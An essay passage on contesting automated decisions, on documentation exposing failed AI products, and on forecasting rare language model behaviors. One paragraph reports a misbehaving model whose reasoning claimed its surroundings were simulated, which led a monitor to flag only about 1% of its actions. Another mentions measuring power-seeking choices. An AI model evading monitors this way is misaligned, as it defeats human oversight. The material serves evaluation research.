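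A claimant also has to check which date governs her case before relying on these documentation duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied them to benefit software from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that the explanations will be good enough. When a model is too complex to trace, developers use techniques that approximate its reasoning from outside, and the approximation may be wrong. Douglas therefore wants to limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret. Idaho's formulas were about as easy to interpret as formulas can be, yet the officials using them still could not explain the cuts, which suggests that this limit would help but not be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues are also skeptical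 that common explanation techniques help people contest decisions. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives a person the smallest change to her details that would have altered the result. This can expose a wrong entry in her record, but it helps little when her details are correct and the model has misjudged her.

### Designing systems that people can contest

"Contestability by design" is the proposal to build ways of challenging decisions into a system before anyone uses it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* summarizes recommendations from a workshop on government AI. The participants included a disabled woman who had struggled to challenge the Idaho agency's decisions. Under these recommendations, agencies should notify the public before adopting a system and tell individuals when one has helped decide their cases. They should also test the appeal process on realistic examples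 before launch and avoid AI techniques that are incompatible with contestability. Claimants should be able to present evidence relevant to the legal standard even if the software has no field for it.

The recommendation on contracts may matter most. It would require vendors to make contestability a core feature and stop them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. In Idaho, for example, the department planned its replacement system around a commercial assessment, but it had no right to show participants the manual that assessors follow. The publisher refused to let participants see the manual, although it sold copies on its website for $130, and in 2023 it declined to renew the contract.

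*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing such arrangements by whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. Idaho's appeals would have failed this test on the undefined "health and safety" standard alone.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability more formally, at two levels. At the explanation level, every decision must come with an explanation that each affected person can act on. At the system level, a challenge must be able to succeed, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system, for instance through a model update or an audit. The system-level definition is weak as written, because it requires only that each person could succeed in a challenge on at least one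 input. A system could meet it while rejecting nearly all valid complaints. The paper's overall measure partly makes up for this by including the success rate of the person who fares worst.

They also distinguish contestability by design, where people can inspect the model's logic, from post hoc contestability, where they depend on approximate explanations, audits and appeals. To compare systems they propose a Contestability Assessment Score, which rates eight properties and takes a weighted average:

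score = Σ (weight × rating / maximum rating)

Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenge, traceability and safeguards against retaliation have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations 0.07 each.

In Moreira and colleagues' main example, a hospital uses AI to help diagnose chest X-rays. Patients have no formal appeal process, nobody proactively tells them they can object, and only clinicians can raise a challenge. The system still scores 0.551 out of 1 on their scale. They estimate that a package of improvements would raise the score to 0.927, but that total gives full marks for openness, which they list as 1 out of 2. Using the listed rating, the score would be 0.867.

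The weighted sum is a bigger problem than the arithmetic slip because it lets a good explanation make up for the lack of an appeal process. A person who has no way to appeal can't use the explanation. Idaho's spreadsheet, once public, could have earned the full 0.30 for explainability even though hearing officers still had no power to change a budget. The score is more useful as a checklist, with attention to the lowest-scoring item.

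### Whether an aggregate document can show that one decision was wrong

Even a perfect model card might seem useless to someone disputing a single output, since a 15% error rate is compatible with her decision being among the 85% that were right. The Idaho court's remark about averages hurt the state but supports this argument just as much, because a bad average can't prove that one person's budget was inadequate any more than a good one can prove it was adequate. In the ruling that struck down the tool, the court likewise declined to decide whether budget cuts put particular plaintiffs at serious risk of ending up in an institution, because their disabilities and circumstances differed too much.

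Yet the same plaintiffs won the claim about the tool largely on aggregate evidence, without first proving that each of their budgets was wrong. US courts decide how much process a person is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error under the current procedure along with the likely value of better safeguards, and the burden on the government. The risk of error is a property of the procedure, so figures for many people are the natural evidence of it.

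Aggregate figures can also justify reviewing an individual case. In the earlier worked example, 60% of the flags in group B were wrong if the software caught few cheats, and 20% were wrong if it caught many. If it caught few, an honest claimant could point out that, before anyone opened her file, her flag was more likely to be wrong than right. This doesn't prove that she is honest, but a 60% chance of error is surely high enough to meet Huang and Grote's standard for a review. Even a 20% chance might be high enough when a mistake would take away someone's income.

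The argument also assumes that every general document consists of averages. The assessment manual in the Idaho dispute is a counterexample. It was the same for everyone and contained nothing about any individual. The state argued that participants did not need it because each would get a notice with the ratings and the scoring key. A magistrate judge disagreed in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Only the manual set out what an assessor should consider when scoring an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, the judge wrote, a participant could not prove that the assessor had made a mistake, and a complete ban on access "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The judge left open whether participants needed the whole manual or only parts of it, and suggested that giving independent assessors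 access might be an alternative.

A participant who has the manual and her own ratings can show, without statistics, that the assessor departed from the instructions. The benefit claimant could similarly show that the agency departed from the software's model card if the "Intended use" section restricted the software to picking claims for a person to check, and the agency's file on her showed that nobody had checked hers.

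## How documentation exposes systems that do not work

The benefit claimant could also complain more broadly that the fraud software does not do the job its vendor sells it for. Raji and colleagues think people make this complaint too rarely, because critics of AI, like its promoters, assume without saying so that deployed systems work.

Promoters of AI systems have an obvious reason to assume that the systems work. Critics can make the same assumption, which Raji and colleagues describe using Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for supposedly steering voters with personality profiles. People who warned of its power were helping to advertise a product that was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

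The assumption also affects what auditors check. Auditors of hiring software mostly test whether it selects applicants from protected groups at no less than four fifths of the rate for others, and rarely test whether it picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would usually pass, despite being useless for identifying good employees.

This criticism applies more to policy documents than to lawyers. Raji and colleagues cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found only one suggesting that AI should be made to fulfill public expectations. But the Idaho plaintiffs had built their case on a tool's unreliability years earlier.

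### Four families of failure

Raji and colleagues started from a crowdsourced database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They then tagged each case with a cause and merged the tags over several rounds. This method can show that products fail in many ways, but not what share of products fail, because a database of controversies leaves out systems that nobody complained about.

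Some products are built to do something impossible. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could infer criminality from a face, although nothing in a face reveals it. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the data does not exist. Predicting crime requires accurate records of where crimes happen, but police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. A high test score does not show that these products work, just as it does not for a fraud model tested on investigators' unchecked notes. A critic should check the model card's "Evaluation data" section for what was counted as a correct answer.

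Engineering failures come from the developer's choices. The design may favor the wrong kind of error, or the team may build a reasonable design badly, as in Idaho. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outside researchers found that its risk estimates were poor in other hospitals. Developers may also leave out a safety feature. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm in 2014 because users could switch it off with a wave, and the sensor sometimes detected one by mistake. Raji and colleagues put benefit systems without a working appeal process in the same group.

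Other systems pass the developer's tests and fail after deployment. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, its language model returned a list of things not to do. People can also fool a system on purpose, for example by wearing a printed mask in front of a face recognition camera. Or they can use it in ways its designers did not plan for, as when police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches.

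The last category is communication failures. ScaleFactor sold software that would supposedly replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. These failures are probably the easiest to prove from documents, because one of the documents contains the false claim.

### The English tests

In February 2014 the BBC broadcast footage of organized cheating at two British centers that ran an English exam for visa applicants. Stand-ins were taking the speaking test in place of candidates. The exam's owner, an American non-profit called Educational Testing Service (ETS), then ran voice recognition software on its recordings to find the same voice under several names. Two trained listeners checked each match.

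According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), ETS marked 33,663 British tests "invalid" and 22,476 "questionable", and cleared 2,222. The audit gives the share under suspicion as 97%, the sum of two rounded percentages, but the counts give 96%. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could identify them. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, some perhaps for other reasons.

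Much of the alleged cheating did happen. Of the people with invalid results, 92% had scored as fluent speakers, whereas the scores of people ETS cleared resembled those on similar exams. By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people of organized fraud. But 100 of the people accused of being professional stand-ins had scored below the level required for study in Britain, even though a stand-in would be hired for good English. The Home Office had not investigated this discrepancy.

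Raji and colleagues classify the case as a design failure, because far more effort went into catching cheats than into protecting honest candidates. They report estimates of the system's error rate from 1% to 30%, but this range combines different quantities. The 30% was an upper limit, given by an expert for the National Union of Students, on how often human listeners make mistakes. The same expert thought the software might misjudge between 1% and 20% of recordings. A candidate was wrongly accused only if both the software and the listeners were wrong. If both worst rates apply and the errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and 6% of the invalid tests is about 2,020. That is close to the expert's upper figure of 2,000 people. The Home Office's expert put the rate well below 1%, or fewer than 350 people.

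The experts disagreed about whether the number of innocent people was in the hundreds or might be as high as 2,000, and neither had the evidence to settle it. The lower estimate started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS exam. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were. ETS had run no pilot on this exam and had no control group, such as recordings from candidates whose identity was certain.

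ETS had assured the Home Office that the technology was suitable for the task, a claim too vague to test. Documentation would have exposed the problem if it had stated how many of every 100 tests that ETS marked invalid on this exam came from people who spoke for themselves. To give that number, ETS would have had to run the missing control test. Leaving the number blank would have been nearly as informative, because it would have shown that ETS did not know it.

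The Home Office needed that number most, because it could have waited before revoking anyone's visa. In June 2014 it sent five officials to ETS to learn about the process and listen to a few recordings. None had expertise in voice recognition, and the Home Office took action against students for two years without an expert opinion.

Tribunals also needed the error rate, to help them decide how much weight to give the label "invalid". In 2016 judges held that the government's evidence as a whole was narrowly sufficient, which left each student to prove their innocence. Even with an error rate, a student would have needed the original recording, with its time and place, but ETS supplied only clips. One man had bank records showing that he was in London on the day the Home Office said his test took place in Leicester. He was told this proved nothing, because he could still have used a stand-in.

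Appeals did not produce a reliable error rate either. Students won about 40% of the first-level appeals that ended in a win for one side, but many won on other grounds, such as family life. The Home Office analyzed only its first 385 defeats. In 17% of them the student had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the government had failed to prove cheating.

### Amazon Rekognition

Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer sets a threshold, and the software reports every pair above it as a possible match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

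Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, on its default settings, to search 25,000 public arrest photos for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who made up 20% of Congress.

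Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. The company had by then published several.

| Date | Threshold | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 85% | An Amazon blog post, written with an Oregon sheriff's office, on searching arrest photos |
| July 2018 | 80% | The default setting, and an example on Amazon's website of matching employees to their badges |
| July 26, 2018 | 95% | A spokeswoman's statement on what Amazon recommended to police |
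| July 27, 2018 | 99% | A blog post by Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon |

Most of the dates come from the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. The New York Times (2018) reported the badge example and the 95% figure. Wood (2018) wrote in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* that 80% suits many general uses but not public safety, and that Amazon "continue[s] to recommend" at least 99% to police.

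Amazon had a point, because the ACLU's test at an 80% threshold does not show how the product performs at 99%. But the only police client Amazon had acknowledged was the same Oregon sheriff's office, and its spokesperson told Gizmodo in early 2019 that it did not set a threshold. According to the Daily Herald, every search showed deputies five possible matches, however weak, without their scores.

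The sheriff's office had a reasonable defense. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. An Amazon spokesperson then told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% advice were not using the product irresponsibly. Together, Amazon's statements left critics with nothing to disprove, because Amazon treated a bad result at a low threshold as the tester's mistake but accepted that police could use no threshold and still be responsible customers.

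A useful claim would have tied the threshold to the use and stated the consequences. For example, the ACLU's result suggests that at the default setting, a search for someone who is not among 25,000 arrest photos returns a false match about one time in 19. Police forces needed that figure before their first search, and so did defense lawyers whose clients came to police attention through such a match. Amazon had written advice about thresholds, but Raji and colleagues say it was buried in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it did not know it should change the default.

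Amazon's documentation later improved. AWS, its cloud computing division, publishes a "service card" for Rekognition that describes intended uses and notes a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations. The edition covering the October 2024 release also gives results from an outside laboratory. At a threshold of 95, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs showing different people in each of six groups defined by skin tone and gender.

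The figure describes a single comparison, but a search makes thousands, so it doesn't show that searches rarely return false matches. The ACLU's test made 535 × 25,000 comparisons, or about 13.4 million. If each of the 28 members had one false match, Rekognition still correctly rejected 99.9998% of the pairs. At the laboratory's worst rate, a search of 25,000 faces would return a false match about 3% of the time, and a search of a million would return 1.2 false matches on average. The laboratory also used sharp, well-lit photos, which police often lack. The card warns that larger collections carry more risk, but a police chief would have to do this multiplication to learn how much more.

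### A claim, a use and an outside test

Neither the ACLU nor the auditors had to explain how the software reached its results. To prove a functionality failure, a critic needs a stated claim, an intended use, and a test run by someone other than the vendor under the conditions of that use. The English-test case had no precise claim and no proper test. Amazon changed its claim about thresholds after the ACLU tested the product.

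A recent American case had all three. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took action against Workado, which sold software that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the allegations. Workado claimed that the software was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. Testing showed that the software was about 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI.

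The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. This limitation probably explains the failure, and a datasheet would have revealed it to prospective buyers. But even without an explanation, the gap between 98% and 53% would be equally strong evidence that the product did not work as claimed.

The 53% figure is less useful to a writer whose work the detector has wrongly labeled as AI. She needs the false positive rate, because a program that labeled everything as AI would score 100% on AI text and mislabel all human writing.

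Sometimes an outside test exists but the right people never see it. British police can search the custody photographs in their national database for a suspect's face. In December 2025 the Home Office published an evaluation of the search software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. It measured how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold. At a lower threshold setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

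These are the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for in 2018. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and uneven performance across racial groups, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only a week before it responded in public. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

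The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and expected to bring it into use in 2026. A better algorithm would not fix mistakes by the people using it. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. Some users had searched with blurred photos or photos of several people. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month, the government announced a new law and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition.

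### Remedies for a product that does not work

Raji and colleagues, writing about American law, argue that a functionality failure opens up legal remedies that already exist for products such as toasters and cars. The simplest remedy is the one the FTC used against Workado. The agency can act against any materially misleading claim about a consumer product, without showing that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. It can also act against an unfair practice, meaning one that causes substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which other benefits do not outweigh.

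The final order against Workado in effect requires the company to document its claims about how well its detectors work. It may make such a claim only if it has reliable evidence, which it must keep, and it must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. Workado must also email its customers about the settlement, but the order provides nothing for people whose writing the detector misjudged.

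Warranty law has the same limitation. A seller implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows of it and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. If the fraud software fails, the benefit agency might recover roughly what it paid. The claimant did not buy the software, so that sum would not include her unpaid benefit. Fraud law allows larger awards, but someone has to prove that the seller knowingly misled the victim.

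Product liability law looks more promising for the claimant, because an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product without having bought or used it. But when Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022, no court had reached a product liability verdict over defective software. Judges were unsure whether software counts as a product, and they tended to send purely financial losses to contract law. Her loss is mostly financial. Courts also struggle to say how much testing is enough, because no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs.

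Raji and colleagues reply that their cases involve basic failures, which courts can assess without such fine judgment. They also cite the "malfunction doctrine", which lets a plaintiff use circumstantial evidence that a product failed to do what it was plainly meant to do as proof of a defect. The doctrine would help a plaintiff who has no access to the code, but it does not settle whether software is a product.

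Evidence that a system does not work may help a claimant most in a due process case like the one the Idaho plaintiffs won. It also makes discrimination cases easier, since an employer has to show that its hiring test predicts something relevant before a court weighs that benefit against the harm to a protected group.

Raji and colleagues also suggest that organizations catch failures earlier by borrowing methods from aerospace, where engineers list how each component could fail and what would happen as a result. They concede that companies rarely publish internal audits and have little incentive to do so. Procurement seems the better opportunity, because a buyer can refuse to pay. The benefit agency could require the vendor to state a false positive rate in the contract, and have someone else measure it on the agency's old claims before the software flags anyone.

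### A capable model and a product that is fit for its use

None of these failures shows what frontier models, the most capable at a given time, can do. Idaho used formulas in a spreadsheet, and Workado's detector did badly on text that it had not learned to classify. Raji and colleagues' examples are weak evidence about frontier models because models have improved enormously since 2022, and a modern one would be much less likely to give someone the wrong list during a seizure.

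But a more capable model would fix only some of the failures in their list. No model can recover a face from a photograph with too little detail, or detect criminality from even a detailed one. A better model also wouldn't give a hearing officer the power to change a budget, or let a deputy see a score that the screen does not show. These are problems with the whole product, which includes the threshold, the data and the people who act on the output.

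The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review of the risks of general-purpose models, reprints Raji and colleagues' list of failures. It warns that some failures appear only in realistic use, so even an informative evaluation of a model may not support firm statements about whether a product works.

Suppose the vendor rebuilt its fraud software on a frontier model and cited the developer's system card as proof of quality. The card might accurately report excellent results in mathematics and programming. The claimant's lawyer would still need to know how often the new software flags honest applicants for unemployment benefit, which only a test on benefit claims could show.

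## What a prediction of model behavior must state

A test on benefit claims would show how the rebuilt fraud software handles one job that the agency has already defined. The evaluator has no predefined job on which to test the new model, because people will use it for purposes nobody can list in advance.

A usable prediction must state the behavior, how it will be detected, which situations the prediction covers, the expected rate with its uncertainty, and how the prediction will later be checked. For example, an evaluator might predict that in a new chatbot's first 30 days, it will claim to have read a source it never opened, and that this will happen in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, with a 95% interval of 10 to 40. The evaluator would also name the model that will grade a random sample of 500,000 real conversations, and the developer would publish the count within 60 days.

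### Why each part matters

Small changes in how an evaluator defines a behavior can greatly change its rate. To predict how often a model would give dangerous instructions, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used three definitions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*: the model produces one particular sentence, produces a telling keyword at the right point in that sentence, or uses the keyword anywhere in an answer of its own. The first definition misses the same instructions in a different word order, and the third could count an answer that mentions the keyword only in a warning.

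When a behavior is rare, even a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate its measured rate. Suppose the behavior occurs in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and the grading model catches every case but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 conversations without the behavior. It will flag about 120 conversations per 100,000, about 100 of them wrongly, so the measured rate will be six times too high. Most fraud flags can be wrong for the same reason when few claimants cheat. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to disclose the version of the grading model, the prompt they gave it, and how far people checked its work.

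The detection rate also depends on what the detector reads. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its AI monitors would have flagged about 1% of a misbehaving model's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the actions as permitted. When the investigators removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

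A predicted rate also means little unless the prediction states which prompts it covers. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) defines a forecasting problem as a set of prompts and a statistic of the model's answers to them. The forecaster must estimate the statistic without running the model on those prompts, which distinguishes a forecast from a measurement. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely 12 models were to use extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the likelihood varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts. It also warns that a deliberate search for failures can show how a model fails without showing how probable the failure is.

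The evaluator must also specify the unit, such as a message or a conversation. If conversations run to 20 messages and failures are independent, a failure rate of one in 10,000 messages means that about one in 500 conversations contains a failure.

ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. But this interval accounts only for chance in which questions the evaluator drew, not for changes in users' habits or differences between the test and real use. If the evaluator's earlier forecasts have typically been wrong by a factor of three, an interval of 10 to 40 around a prediction of 20 is too narrow, and something like 7 to 60 would be more realistic.

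The later check needs a scoring method chosen in advance. Ordinary squared error would barely distinguish a forecast of one in 100,000 from a forecast of one in a million, since both are nearly zero, yet the first implies ten times as many failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of "proper" scoring rules for such cases. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. The proposed rules are also adjustably asymmetric, which should let a developer penalize underestimates more heavily. That seems right for safety, because an underestimate gives false reassurance, while an overestimate mostly wastes time.

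### Four forecasting tasks, from easiest to hardest

The same five parts are much easier to fill in for some forecasts than for others.

| Task | Example | Evidence the evaluator has |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar behavior in familiar use | How often the current chatbot will invent a source next month | Counts from this month |
| Changed rates in a new model | How often its successor will do so for the same users | The successor's answers to the same kinds of request |
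| Familiar behavior in new situations | How often it will do so when it works alone for hours on legal research | Tests in similar situations, and a theory of what carries over |
| New kinds of behavior | What it will do that nobody has yet named | Almost none |

Counting is enough for the first task as long as the users and the model stay the same. For the second, Williams and colleagues used a new model to replay real conversations. The rates they predicted were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but their forecast for calculator hacking was off by much more. The third task is harder because there are no records of the new situations to replay.

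Wholly new behavior does not fit the format, because nobody can define a behavior for the grading model before someone has named it, and without a grading model there is no rate to predict. The evaluator could still forecast surprises in general, such as how many behaviors the developer will have to add to its watch list in the six months after release. She might also achieve weak predictability by ruling out particular disasters.

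The order is not strict, since a successor trained very differently could be harder to predict than the old model in a slightly unfamiliar setting. Still, the ranking helps explain why the two traditions need different documents. The claimant's lawyer mostly needs the first row, because the fraud software has a fixed job and a record of past flags. Researchers in the safety tradition worry most about the last two rows.

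*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), an Anthropic paper that predates the current system cards, pointed out that a model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Particular abilities, however, can appear abruptly. A developer could therefore be confident that its next model would be better on average without knowing what it would be able to do. More recent work tries to predict specific behaviors as well as averages.

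### What a clean test can rule out

Often the evaluator's evidence is that she tested for a failure and never saw it. Suppose she runs *n* independent tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the model passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, she finds the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

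(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* this limit is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The model may never fail, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 100 million, the evaluator would need about 300 million clean tests, or three for every real conversation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling takes too much computing power. At 10⁻⁹, the evaluator would need three billion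 clean runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that events developers never observed will become prominent once a model is in use.

Even the 3/*n* guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws her tests from the deployment distribution. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind that her tests leave out, and the model fails in a tenth of those. It will fail 100,000 times in 100 million conversations, more than three times the limit of 30,000 implied by the formula, and her 10,000 tests could still find no failures. If she makes the tests harder than real use, finding no failures is more reassuring, but she can't use the formula to calculate how much more.

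The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grading model detects every failure. If her 10,000 tests are 100 questions with 100 rewordings each, and failure depends mainly on the question, she has learned little more than she would from 100 tests, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. If the grading model misses half the failures, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

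A system card that reports zero failures should state the number of test prompts, their source, and how often the grading model misses a failure. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether "no failures observed" rules out 30,000 failures in deployment or three million.

### Extrapolating from many samples to rare failures

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how likely a prompt is to produce the behavior being tested, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when tried once, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. For some definitions of the behavior, they can calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise they have to sample many answers to the same prompt, which takes far more computation.

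They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and let *ψ*(*n*) = −log(−log *Q*(*n*)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large *n* the relationship is often close to a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* · *ψ*(*n*) + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest values in the test set and extend the line, so −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log *Q* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time. An evaluator could make this prediction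 after testing 1,000 prompts and seeing only refusals.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts had a larger average error, 2.4, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

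A second experiment tested predictions of misaligned actions, such as choosing the option that gives the model more power. The average absolute error in the predicted probability was only 0.05. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks a misaligned answer may act differently when it has real tools.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that this may fail because attackers adapt and users find new applications. They also assume that the trend they extrapolate stays linear. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, and they think reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the last three.

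A later paper, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), gives more reasons for caution. It examines a related method, which estimates whether the severity of the worst outputs keeps rising or levels off. The paper proposes that researchers commit in advance to several checks, including whether the fitted curve matches the data and whether the result holds when the cutoff for "extreme" changes.

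Researchers can also study rare failures by pushing a model to fail more often, collecting the failures, and calculating how likely each one would have been without the push. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested such estimates on insecure code, where a failure can take several forms. When the pushed model missed many of the forms that occur naturally, the estimates fell far below the true count. They could also be far above it if one rare failure appeared once and dominated the calculation. So this approach works best when researchers already know roughly what the failures look like.

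Even a good estimate for single prompts has to be scaled up to the number of prompts in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a formula like the one for clean tests. If 99.99% of prompts are below some level of danger, the chance that at least one of 10,000 prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

### Predicting from what a task demands

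Extrapolation requires prompts like the ones the model will receive. For an unfamiliar task, an evaluator could instead predict performance by working out which abilities the task requires and whether the model has them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 15 language models and 63 tasks in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

Researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, each running from 0 to "5+". The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of a human panel. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems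 that typically demand level 2, and 13.3% on a set of hard olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so a model card that reported only one of these scores would be a poor guide to the other.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The programs scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also accurate on average, with an error of about 0.04 even on new benchmarks.

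The averages combine models whose results differed. In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the figure for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 already answered 84% of the set correctly. Models have become far more capable since then, so an evaluator today would need much harder questions and longer scales.

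A baseline program that predicted success from the words in each question did nearly as well on familiar tasks, scoring 0.81, but fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. It had presumably learned which topics went with success in the old questions. Ratings of what a question demands carry over to new benchmarks better, though still imperfectly.

The approach assumes that the scales capture what makes a new task hard, and that the training questions include similar combinations of demands. A more basic limitation for the evaluator is that the scales measure what a model can do, while most of the behaviors she worries about depend on what it is inclined to do. A model that invents a source may be able to open the real one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others add scales for inclinations, but someone would first have to work out which features of a situation make a model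 inclined to behave in these ways.

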